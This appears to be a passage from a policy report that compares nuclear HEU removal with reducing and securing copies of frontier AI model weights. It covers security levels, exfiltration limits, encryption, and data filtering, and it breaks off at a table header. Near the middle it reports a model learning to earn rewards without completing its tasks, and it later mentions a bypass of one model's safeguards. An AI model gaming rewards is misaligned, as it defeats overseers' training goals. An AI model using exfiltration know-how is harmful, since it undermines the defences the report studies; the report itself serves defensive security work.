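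Bunn and Harrell list 20 countries and territories that had eliminated all such material by the end of 2011. Fourteen did so over the 17 years from 1992 to 2008, and six in 2009 and 2010. The summit's effect may have been smaller than this faster pace suggests, because three of the six finished in 2009, the year before the summit, and none of the 20 finished in 2011. Several of the removals had also begun much earlier, with first shipments from Serbia in 2002 and Libya in 2004. The approaching summit may have hurried governments into finishing work that was already well advanced. Ukraine is better evidence for the summits' effect, since its government had earlier decided to keep the HEU and then gave it up by a date its president had announced to other leaders.

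The last summit was in 2016. NTI found that no country cleared its civilian HEU in the eight years before March 2026. Countries no longer had a regular deadline, which may be part of the reason, but most of the willing owners had already acted by then.

Concern for status could also delay a removal. Libya briefly held up a shipment because its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was annoyed at how the United States had treated him since he gave up his weapons programmes in 2003.

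### Belarus, South Africa and Russia

Belarus had at least 170 kg of fresh HEU, including about 40 kg of weapon-grade material, at its Sosny research centre near Minsk, where the research reactor had not run since 1989. President Alexander Lukashenko reportedly called the uranium a national treasure in 2003 and said Belarus would never part with it. American officials had little to offer because the United States was trying to isolate his government and Congress had limited aid to Belarusian state institutions. They discussed technical matters with the centre's scientists and relied on Russia to raise other matters.

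Belarus later agreed to eliminate all its HEU in return for help with a new research assembly at Sosny, and it removed some. It withdrew the pledge after the United States imposed sanctions over charges of election-rigging. Talks were continuing in early 2012. The United States wanted to punish Lukashenko's government but also needed its consent to remove the uranium. Once Belarusian leaders understood how much the uranium mattered to Washington, they could use it as leverage.

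South Africa kept hundreds of kilograms of HEU left over from its abandoned nuclear weapons programme. By 2012 it had converted its research reactor and was switching its isotope production to LEU, so it no longer needed the stock. The uranium would have been worth tens of millions of dollars after downblending. In November 2007, two groups of armed men attacked the Pelindaba site, where the HEU was stored. South Africa improved the site's security but made no commitment to give up the HEU.

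South Africa's reasons for refusing were political. It had met its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Its officials asked why they should do more than the treaty required when, in their view, the nuclear powers had done less. Bunn and Harrell suggested offering South Africa a leading role in making the whole of Africa free of weapons-usable material. Unlike the money offered, this would have appealed to the country's standing as a leader on disarmament.

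Russia's government maintained that all its nuclear material was secure and that it had no need to consolidate it. It also had commercial reasons to prefer the existing arrangement. Russia took back Soviet-supplied fuel from other countries, but insisted that the United States pay the full cost, including a reprocessing charge that earned Russian plants a good profit. Converting reactors inside Russia, by contrast, would have cost money. Russia was also expanding its isotope business with reactors that used HEU as both fuel and targets. When Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin agreed in 2005 to support conversion, Russia had the words "in third countries" added, which exempted its own reactors.

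Russian employees had their own reasons to resist. Some reportedly earned more because they worked with dangerous materials. At one site with about 10,000 employees, only a few worked at the main research reactor, yet staff feared that closing it would be "the end" for the whole site.

### Reactors that never need new fuel

Many critical assemblies and pulse reactors use so little fuel that the first load lasts for the life of the reactor. Their operators do not need new HEU, so a supplier cannot attach conditions to it. They also have no regular discharge of spent fuel for anyone to take away. Free LEU fuel has little appeal because they already have all the fuel they need and would need a new licence to use it.

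Bunn and Harrell proposed that the United States offer to buy HEU from any country that would stop producing and importing it, at about $25,000 per kilogram for uranium enriched to 90 percent. At that price, the 833 kg in BIGR, a Russian pulse reactor, would have been worth about $21 million. Ten tons would have cost $250 million, although transport and processing would probably have cost more than the uranium. The offer would also have covered wealthy countries such as Germany, France and Canada, which held most of the civilian HEU outside the United States and Russia and received no American incentives for giving it up.

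They also wanted to help little-used reactors close, by guaranteeing jobs for a time or paying for scientists to work at other reactors. IAEA experts had estimated that the world would need only 30 to 40 of its roughly 260 research reactors in the long term. Bunn and Harrell advised keeping this work separate from the conversion programme, because an operator who suspected that the visiting engineers really wanted to close the reactor would be less likely to cooperate on new fuel.

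### The charge of a double standard

Ukrainian officials, like South Africa's, asked why the United States was so concerned about a small stock under international inspection when it and Russia had so much more. About 98 percent of the world's HEU was in military stocks, which the programmes to remove civilian material did not cover. Naval reactors, mostly American and Russian, used nearly three tons of HEU a year, about four times as much as all the world's research reactors.

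The usual American answer would be that the programmes aim to prevent theft, and that the large military stocks are much better guarded than a university reactor. This is reasonable as a point about risk, but it does not address the complaint about fairness. It also does not justify the 2005 isotope exemption, which let civilian use of HEU continue for the benefit of a few companies when an alternative was feasible. While that exemption lasted, the United States was asking other countries to accept costs that it had spared its own isotope suppliers.

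Potter and Nurick recommended presenting each removal as part of a worldwide end to civilian HEU that would include American and Russian sites. That would have answered part of the complaint without waiting for nuclear disarmament, though it is hard to know how much difference it would have made. The complaint was not insurmountable for Ukraine, which gave up its HEU while the United States and Russia still had their huge military stocks, but no offer had overcome it in South Africa by 2012.

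### Which incentives mattered most

Most of the countries that gave up all their HEU no longer needed it. Kazakhstan's plant had stopped making submarine fuel, Serbia's main reactor was idle, and the scientists at Kharkiv hardly used their stock. Reactors that were still running were generally converted first, so their HEU was surplus by the time it left. American officials also concentrated on what they called the "low-hanging fruit", meaning countries with little political resistance. The number of countries cleared is therefore a poor guide to how well the same offers would work on a reluctant owner.

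Belarus and South Africa showed that having no use for the uranium was not enough to make an owner give it up. The price offered also had little influence. Serbia was promised about $160,000 for each kilogram of fresh HEU, including money from the foundation and the IAEA, compared with at most about $67,000 for Kazakhstan's more highly enriched material. The amounts differed because the owners wanted different things, and Serbia wanted a solution to its spent fuel. In the successful deals for idle stocks, the offer met the institute's needs and the government wanted better relations with the United States. In Belarus, such a deal failed quickly when relations worsened.

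Owners who were still using HEU responded to different pressures. They gave it up when they had a workable substitute and a supplier or large customer could make it difficult to continue with HEU. South Africa is the clearest comparison because it faced both kinds of decision. Its isotope producer, which had revenue to protect, accepted a grant and changed its process. That producer is the nearest parallel here to an AI developer selling access to its model. The government kept its old weapons material, since it had no commercial use for it and no customer to lose.

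## Where copies of frontier weights exist and how their number can be cut

Copies of frontier weights are harder to count than fuel assemblies because developers make them throughout training and again whenever they add capacity for customers. Cutting their number starts with finding them and working out which ones a single break-in would expose.

### From the first checkpoint to retirement

The first copies appear during training, when the developer regularly saves versions of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a fault does not destroy weeks of work. Checkpoints also let a developer undo mistakes. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, saw signs that its Mythos Preview model was learning to earn rewards without completing its tasks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company went back to a checkpoint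 from before the problem and discarded three days of training. An early checkpoint is of little use to a thief, but one from the last few days of training may be almost as capable as the finished model.

The weights then spread within the company. Researchers need them for experiments, post-training teams train them further, and storage systems may back them up automatically. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected developers to increasingly confine them to data centres.

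Some of these copies are altered, because developers fine-tune a model for particular customers or compress it to run more cheaply. RAND points out that models still perform decently when each weight takes up only 4 bits, so a much smaller file can also be worth stealing. An inventory that lists only exact copies would miss these versions.

A model can exist in many copies before any customer uses it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had developed but not released a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

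To serve customers, a developer loads the weights onto groups of chips in data centres. Each loaded copy is called a replica, and each data centre normally also needs a stored file to load from. Some of these data centres belong to cloud companies or governments. Outside testers often don't need a copy. For example, Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models for hacking ability to work in a sealed environment that connects only to the model's interface, so the weights stay where they are.

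When a newer model replaces an old one, the developer may stop selling the old one but keep its weights. Retiring a model therefore removes replicas, but not necessarily every copy.

### Models on several clouds and government systems

Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* reports that in November 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to partner with all three major American cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, directly and through each of the three clouds. Its older commercial models were available through the same four channels, and some of them still needed the company's stronger level of protection.

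Four sales channels may rely on fewer than four separate sets of weights, because one company can pass requests on to another's data centre. Product names are also a poor guide to the number of sets. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's disclosures, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 has more filters and is on general release, while Mythos 5 is available by invitation. Withdrawing one of them would not remove a set of weights from a data centre that also ran the other.

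Governments have models on their own systems too. Anthropic's February inventory includes Claude Gov, a version of Claude adapted for national security work, on Amazon's separate clouds for Secret and Top Secret material. Users need at least a Secret clearance and must work from accredited networks, and Anthropic did not monitor how they used the model. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, a 2025 paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, reported that Los Alamos National Laboratory was running OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. It warned that each new partner or cloud connection gives attackers another possible way in.

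Copies may also spread to more countries. Jang notes that the American government's AI plan of July 2025 promotes the export of complete AI systems, including models, to allied countries. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes a research project on the security risks of overseas data centres, which companies may want because the United States has limited capacity for new ones. A data centre abroad would place weights under another government's laws and in the care of another set of local staff.

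### How many replicas one model might have

A rough calculation shows how quickly replicas multiply. Every value in the table is an assumption, and none describes a particular company's fleet.

| Assumption | Value | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 2 terabytes (TB) | Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte" |
| Memory on each chip | 288 gigabytes (GB) | Plausible for a leading AI chip |
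| Chips in each rack | 72 | Matches Nvidia's NVL72 racks, which VentureBeat describes |
| Chips for each replica | 18 | Leaves about 60 percent of the memory for handling requests |
| Chips serving this model | 100,800 | Fills 1,400 racks |
| Data centres | 14 | Puts 100 racks in each |

Dividing 100,800 chips by 18 gives 5,600 replicas. If the developer spread each replica over a whole rack to make it faster, there would be 1,400. If the weights took up 4 TB and each replica needed 36 chips, there would be 2,800. In each case the number of replicas is in the thousands and is proportional to the size of the fleet.

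A replica running on 18 chips is split among them, with about 111 GB, or one-eighteenth of the model, on each, so no one could simply pick it up as a file. The stored files are easier to take, and there are far fewer of them. If each of the 14 data centres kept two, there would be 28.

### Counting security domains instead of files

Switching off half the racks in every data centre would remove 2,800 replicas and half the developer's capacity, but would leave a thief just as many data centres to target. The replicas in one data centre usually load from the same stored files, run the same software and depend on the same administrators. A thief who could steal one could probably steal any of them, and would gain nothing from a second.

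The more useful unit is the security domain, a set of systems that share administrators, credentials and controls, so that one failure can expose every copy inside it. The replicas in the example's 14 data centres would be in 14 domains if each centre had an independent operator, but in four if three cloud companies and the developer ran the centres and each used one set of controls for all its sites. This matters when deciding what to close, because leaving one cloud company altogether could remove a domain, while closing one of its five buildings might not.

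Domains can also overlap. A developer that sends new weights to every cloud from a central system may be able to reach copies that the cloud companies also control. Each copy is then exposed to failures at the developer as well as at the cloud company that holds it. If the developer left one cloud, the remaining copies would still be exposed to failures at the developer.

Responsibility overlaps in the same way. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, that examines threats and security gaps. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the draft divides responsibility in shared data centres among the operator, the tenants and the model's owner. A developer with excellent security may therefore still depend on two other organisations. Jang adds that each type of chip has its own security design,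 and that weights are only as safe as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them.

Deciding where one domain ends and another begins takes judgement, because two clouds with different staff may use the same supplier's software, and a flaw in it could expose both. A count of domains is therefore less exact than a count of files, but it is closer to the number of separate defences that all have to hold.

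### Finding the copies and storing them in fewer places

Much of the current advice on reducing copies comes from RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. The table shows what each of the study's five security levels requires for the weights themselves.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Main rules for copies of the weights |
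|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Store them mainly in ordinary cloud data centres, encrypt them and log access |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Keep them only on servers, and block or search for copies that break the rules |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Keep them in a few centrally managed places, with approval for every new full copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolate the storage physically and limit outgoing data with hardware |
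| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Use a completely isolated network, or special devices that cannot release the weights |

Developers need an inventory of weight copies starting at SL2. RAND accepts that researchers may have made untracked copies, so the developer must either prevent such copies or regularly search its network for them. The search has to come before the other measures because a company cannot encrypt, guard or delete a file it does not know about.

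The next measure is to store the weights centrally on a small number of monitored systems. RAND calls this a prerequisite for many other controls and warns that a less secure extra copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security. At SL3, researchers can no longer copy the weights for convenience. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy, and the number of copies is fixed in advance.

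RAND does not set a maximum number of copies at any security level. At SL4, a developer may have several protected sites, each with a complete copy. At SL5, RAND expects a commercial service to need many of the special devices. Its advice targets stray and poorly guarded copies, and a developer could follow all of it while running thousands of replicas.

Anthropic reported some of these measures in 2026. Its February report describes technical controls that stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. In August it said it had also retired old infrastructure configurations and shared internal services. These steps should leave fewer places where a forgotten copy could remain, but the company did not publish the number of storage locations before or after them.

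RAND's higher security levels conflict with the way developers sell their models. RAND suspected that an ordinary cloud service could not meet the SL4 rules on isolated storage, although a more specialised one might. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Anthropic recommends SL4 for the whole industry, with protection against insiders, including the chief executive. The controls in Anthropic's February report were less ambitious. They were meant to stop most non-state attackers but not sophisticated insiders, whom RAND expects a developer to withstand at SL3.

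### Fewer people with access

RAND says that at SL3, no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. Up to 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 may run their own code on them through a system that restricts output. These limits do not cover customers.

Some of the experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unjustified or impossible. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), RAND's Sella Nevo argues that most work at a developer does not require direct access to the full weights, and that the strictest rules would affect only small groups. But RAND acknowledges that popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work give users full access to the weights. Developers would have to replace or rebuild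 these tools before many researchers could give up that access.

Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights, and people with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. In August 2026 it also reported, without giving figures, that it had reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. The reduction covered both human and automated accounts, which matters because software agents do much of the company's work.

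Counting only the employees with permission to read the weights leaves out other people who might be able to reach them. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process weights. Technicians at a cloud company might have such access even though nobody has authorised them to read the weights. When a developer removes its copy from a security domain, these people can no longer reach the weights through that domain.

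Access to a model is less dangerous than a copy of its weights, because the developer can revoke access but can't stop someone who already has a copy from using it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors obtained a key to Anthropic's systems and used Mythos Preview for work outside their assignments. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the weights.

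### Limits on outbound data

The large size of frontier weights helps defenders. A 2 TB file takes about 27 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. For SL4, RAND suggests using hardware such as low-capacity cables to limit all data leaving a protected site to perhaps 5 percent of the size of the weights each year. At that rate, sending the full file would take 20 years.

The real margin is smaller because a thief might need only a compressed version or part of the model. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size, which cuts the 20 years to two or less.

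The limit also has to apply to the total taken out by all accounts. In an example for SL3, RAND suggests letting each approved researcher take out 1 GB of results a month, with no more than 50 accounts. Together they could take out 600 GB a year, or 30 percent of a 2 TB model. In another example, RAND limits the total to less than 1 percent of the model a year, which would be less than 20 GB for a model of that size.

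A tight limit is hard to combine with a public service. Five percent of 2 TB is 100 GB a year, or about 3.2 kilobytes a second. At 4 bytes per token (about three-quarters of a word), the limit allows about 800 tokens a second. If each answer appeared at 50 tokens a second, the site could serve 16 people at once. Compressing the text would help, but a popular service has to answer many thousands of people at once. RAND lets a developer draw the boundary around a single device instead of a whole data centre, and each device would then have its own allowance. In the earlier example, this could leave 18 expensive chips serving 16 people at once.

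The experts argued heatedly over this measure. Some thought it would be extremely useful and barely restrict legitimate work, while others expected it to fail and seriously harm that work. RAND said choosing the right threshold would take more research.

Developers have started with looser limits. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* announced preliminary controls that look for unusual volumes of outgoing data and block suspicious traffic. The company hoped eventually to set the limits low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. In February 2026 it still claimed only that the controls made large thefts slower and easier to detect. By August its computing clusters blocked all outbound traffic by default. This restricts where data can go, but an approved destination might still receive a large amount.

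These limits work only if every storage location has them. In the example with 14 data centres, strict limits at 13 would achieve little if the last had none, because it holds a complete copy of the weights. The same is true of a backup store, a research cluster or a government computer. Each partner that holds the weights needs equivalent limits, and each partner that gives up its copy leaves one fewer place to check.

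### Encryption and destroying keys

Encryption can make a stored copy useless to anyone without the key. RAND's security levels require it from SL1 onwards, and from SL2 the developer must also keep the keys in a dedicated management system. An encrypted backup is a much smaller risk than an unencrypted one, as long as a thief who reaches the backup cannot get the key the same way.

A model has to be decrypted before it can run. Confidential computing protects it at this stage by confining the decrypted weights to a sealed part of the hardware, which runs only approved software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have described how this could work for AI models, using attestation, in which the hardware provides cryptographic evidence of the software it is running. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is valuable, but in 2024 they did not consider it ready for commercial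 use on AI chips. VentureBeat cites a later survey in which 18 percent of organisations were using it in production and 57 percent were testing it. The survey covered organisations in general, so it shows that the technology is maturing but not how many frontier weights it protects.

Destroying a key makes every file encrypted with it unreadable at once, including backups that nobody remembers. This works only if there is no spare key and no decrypted copy. RAND's rules for SL5 forbid any way of recovering a lost key, which would make destruction permanent. But under the same rule, accidentally losing a key could destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer would be tempted to keep a backup encrypted with a different key, and would then have to guard that copy too.

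### Retiring old checkpoints and models

Developers could delete most checkpoints without losing the ability to undo a mistake. Suppose a developer saves the weights every six hours during a 60-day training run, which produces 240 checkpoints. Keeping every checkpoint from the last week and one from each earlier week would leave about 36. Rolling back more than a week could then lose up to an extra week of work from an expensive run.

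Deleting the other 204 would do little to prevent theft if they were all in the same store as the remaining 36. Deleting old checkpoints helps more when they are in archives, on former research clusters or with partners, because it may leave an entire security domain with no weights to steal.

The same applies to finished models. Anthropic's February report lists 19 Claude models or groups of early versions, going back to Claude 1. The oldest are far less capable than current models, so a thief would gain little from stealing them. The harder cases are recent models that have been surpassed but could still help someone do serious harm. Customers may have built products around them, which gives the developer a reason to keep them running in several places.

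Taking a model out of use is a weaker step than deleting it, because the weights still exist and still need guarding. In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Greg Casar wrote that OpenAI had quarantined an internal research model after a security incident. Quarantine can stop people from using a model and preserves evidence for investigators.

### Data centres built only to run models

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that protecting a model in commercial use at that level would need new kinds of hardware. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes building SL5 facilities with proven technologies. Much of the difference appears to come from limiting the facilities to running already trained models, with as few other functions as possible.

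The design divides the data centre into separate parts, so that a failure in one does not automatically expose the others. Data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction, control what passes between the parts. Engineers would use formal methods (mathematical proofs that a system follows its specification) to check the most important components and the rules for exchanging data. The design aims to protect the weights, the model's algorithms and users' data, including from tampering.

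*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes a data centre designed to resist state attackers. Its operators would have to accept delays and interruptions in service, fixed software with no networking, custom-made equipment, very few on-site staff, and restrictions on which physical items can enter. Comer and Young also considered the more familiar approach of adding controls to a general-purpose data centre, but concluded that it had limited potential.

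A company selling access to millions of people could not move its whole service into such a building without removing much of what customers now buy. A model without a network connection could not search the web or work directly on a customer's computer systems. Fixed software would make it slow to add features or replace the model, and custom equipment would make it harder to expand when demand rose.

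RAND therefore recommends these data centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. National security is the clearest fit because many of its users already work on isolated networks. Emergency response is a less obvious fit if the service might be slow or interrupted. RAND also urges interested organisations to begin detailed design and prototyping, so its confidence is based on the individual technologies and not yet on a working facility of this kind.

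If a model is already running on three public clouds, putting it in a secure data centre as well adds another copy and leaves the easier targets in place. The data centre offers the most protection to a model that runs nowhere else. Even then, the developer must protect or erase the copies left over from training, because the design covers only running a finished model. Moving weights into one building also concentrates their value. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) already describes frontier training sites as an unprecedented concentration of value that attracts capable states and sophisticated insiders.

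### What a holder can prove about deletion

A company can provide good evidence that it has erased a known copy. An inspector could watch staff destroy the drives, or check that a secure device had deleted the only key to an encrypted copy. Logs can record who ordered the erasure and when. RAND requires logs that nobody can edit from SL2 onwards, and requires hardware to protect them at SL4.

Matching records can confirm that known uranium has left a site, but they don't show that no other copy of a model's weights exists. A cloud company could return or erase all 20 copies on its list while a twenty-first remained in an unrecorded backup.

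Inspectors could search for extra copies using a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents. The search would find exact copies on the systems they were allowed to examine, but it would miss files encrypted with an unknown key and compressed or fine-tuned versions, which have different fingerprints. Attestation can confirm what one machine is running, but it would not detect copies stored elsewhere.

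Records covering the model's whole history would be better evidence. If a developer had strictly limited the data leaving the systems that held the weights since the first checkpoint, approved every copy and stored the records where nobody could alter them, an unknown copy would be possible but unlikely. An outside inspector could test those controls and check the records against the machines. But the developer has to set up such a system before training begins. Once a model has spent time on laptops or in storage without reliable logs, inspectors cannot later establish how many copies people made.

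## Substitutes for handing over dangerous weights

Most reactor operators could give up highly enriched uranium because low-enriched fuel did nearly the same job, and a thief would have needed an enrichment plant to make a weapon from the low-enriched fuel. Any substitute for a copy of frontier weights has to pass the same test of how much useful work people can still do with it and how much danger remains if someone steals it.

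The four main candidates are remote access, weights locked to particular hardware, smaller models, and models trained without hazardous data. In theory, locked weights are the closest equivalent to low-enriched fuel, but much of the hardware they need does not exist yet.

### Remote access through an interface

*Structured Access* (Shevlane 2022) proposes letting people use an AI model, within limits, without giving them a copy of its weights. The developer can filter requests, close accounts, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. Users cannot retrain the model to remove the restrictions because they do not have the weights.

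Handing over an incomplete file works badly. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users either could not run it or found replacement code online and had the whole system. Shevlane concludes that a developer cannot release enough information for the good uses without also releasing enough for the bad ones.

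Remote access preserves most useful work, and most customers of frontier models already rely on it. A developer can also retrain a model for a customer, or let outside researchers study how it works, without releasing the weights. The main drawback is the safeguards. Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer riskier requests to Fable 5. The safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests too, but they took effect in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average.

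The burden on some professions is much higher than that average. By August, Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Virologists and toxicologists still could not use the model for much of their work.

The developer could make this change only because it still controlled the model. It could also repair the model for the same reason, whereas nobody can recall and repair a stolen file. Earlier in the summer, someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that took the model out of service. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned by 1 July with a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

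Remote access leaves no weights to steal at the customer's site, although a customer might still train an imitation on the model's answers. The copy that serves the customer is as dangerous as before. Remote access is therefore more like closing a reactor and sending its scientists to use another one than like converting the reactor. It can also remove copies held by partners, such as government laboratories and cloud companies. For example, a cloud company could pass its customers' requests to the developer's own data centre, but the developer would then need enough chips there to answer them.

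### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Like the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they are "the same underlying model", according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available only to authorised organisations (Gangwar, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, 2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the only difference is Mythos's more permissive safeguards.

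Fable runs on the same weights as Mythos, and its filters and its switch to a weaker model operate outside those weights. A thief who broke into a data centre that served only Fable would therefore get the weights behind Mythos. Careful vetting of Mythos customers reduces misuse by customers but doesn't limit the harm from a theft.

That harm could be serious. In its *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

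Anthropic also had teams use Mythos 5.2 for demanding research tasks. In results that Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of the 16 participants working on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days. But no team scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model saved much time without producing plans that were likely to work. Someone who stole the weights would have these abilities with even fewer restrictions than the participants had.

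Fable's safeguards don't change the model's weights, just as guards at a reactor protect the fuel without changing it. Selling Fable instead of Mythos to the general public makes sense, but a site that holds Fable needs the same protection against theft as one that holds Mythos.

### Weights locked to particular hardware

A developer could combine encryption, confidential computing and attestation so that only approved machines could run the weights. The developer's key server would release the decryption key only after verifying which chip and software a machine was using. Someone who copied the file from storage could not decrypt it on an unapproved machine.

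Locking the weights to approved machines preserves almost all useful work, because those machines run the full model. The developer loses some flexibility, since it can use only chips with the right security features and has to rebuild research tools that read the weights directly. If the lock holds, a stolen file is harmless, which is an even better result than low-enriched uranium offers.

The lock is easier to undo than a change of fuel, though, because a typical encryption key is only 32 bytes long. Limits on outgoing data might delay the theft of a 2-terabyte file for years, but they cannot stop the theft of a key that a person could write on a slip of paper. The key therefore has to stay inside hardware that no employee can read. Even then, a thief might find a flaw in the sealed part of the chip and take the weights after the chip has decrypted them. Such a flaw could expose every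 data centre that uses that type of chip.

Some organisations already use confidential computing, but experts still treat using it to protect AI weights as unfinished work. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts which work would do most for AI security. Using confidential computing to protect weights and other important components came fourth in importance, and a "tamper-proof secure weight module" came eighth.

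The module would be specialised hardware that protects weights from theft or misuse, ideally by holding them permanently and releasing only the model's answers. Engineers have yet to design and build it. The ranking shows that experts want these protections, but it is not evidence that the protections would withstand an attack by a state. They would also have to cover every copy of the weights, since a single unencrypted checkpoint left over from training would defeat them.

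### Smaller models for local use

A developer could keep its best model at a few sites and give a smaller one to anyone who needs a local copy. How well the smaller model could replace the best one depends on the task. Anthropic said that Fable 5's lead over its other models grew as tasks became longer and more complex. A smaller model might therefore be good enough to summarise documents or answer routine questions but fall well short on a large programming project. Anthropic made a similar substitution when it sent Fable 5's risky requests to Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 was its next most capable model, so the example is little evidence of how well a model small enough to run on a customer's own computers would do.

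A less capable model is less dangerous to lose, but may still be too dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those models are now well behind the frontier. In the research exercise with Mythos 5.2, the comparable estimate for the less capable Opus 5.5 was 8.4 working days, more than half the Mythos figure.

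A thief could also improve a stolen model much more cheaply than they could further enrich low-enriched uranium, which requires an enrichment plant. Bengio and colleagues find that gains in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as letting a model do more computation before it answers, and thieves could use many of the same techniques. A developer deciding whether a small model is safe to lose therefore has to allow for what people will learn to do with it later.

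### Models trained without hazardous data

Filtering the training data is the most direct parallel to conversion, because it changes the weights themselves. The developer removes text on a hazardous subject before pre-training, so the model never learns it. The older alternative, unlearning, suppresses the knowledge after training, but a thief can usually reverse this with a few hundred steps of retraining.

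In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments on language models. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Their software flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list taken from papers on potentially dangerous biology. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, removing 8.42 percent of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 percent in a final phase that used higher-quality text. In a milder version, a second program checked the documents flagged in the final phase and restored the harmless ones, lowering the share removed there to 4.96 percent.

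The filtered models did no better than chance on hazardous biology questions when they had to judge each possible answer separately. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers. The filtering held up throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training.

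Any filter depends on labelling documents correctly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* was set to catch 98 percent of hazardous documents, more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Shilov and colleagues tried to limit the effect of labelling mistakes by reserving some of a model's parameters for the hazardous subject. Text labelled hazardous could change only the reserved parameters, and the model was trained on harmless text with those parameters switched off. Unlabelled text could change any parameter, but hazardous material in it mostly changed the reserved ones. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

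The test of this method used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia, and the goal was to remove its knowledge of biology. The method slowed the learning of other subjects by 6 percent. Restoring the lost biology took 92 million tokens of retraining, compared with 13 million after unlearning and 85 to 92 million after ordinary filtering. The method was therefore about as hard to reverse as filtering, but it tolerated labelling errors better.

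It could also give a developer two different sets of weights from one training run. The developer could keep the complete version at a few secure sites and send out only the version without the hazardous part. Unlike Fable and Mythos, the two versions would be different files, and losing the second would be less dangerous than losing the first.

The separation is harder in a model that has already learned the subject. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move hazardous biology knowledge into removable parts of a trained model. After those parts were cut out, the remaining parameters still accounted for 30.5 to 36.6 points of the model's score on a hazardous-biology test, and removing that remaining knowledge took a further cleanup.

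Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the model was only as bad as an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The 7,000-fold difference measures how little medicine the model learned, and a thief would not need 7,000 times the computing power to restore the missing knowledge.

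Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the 20 percent of the text that was most medical and then, after every 50 training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. The table compares the four sets of experiments.

| Experiment | Largest model (parameters) | Material removed | Effect on other abilities | Resistance to retraining |
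|---|---|---|---|---|
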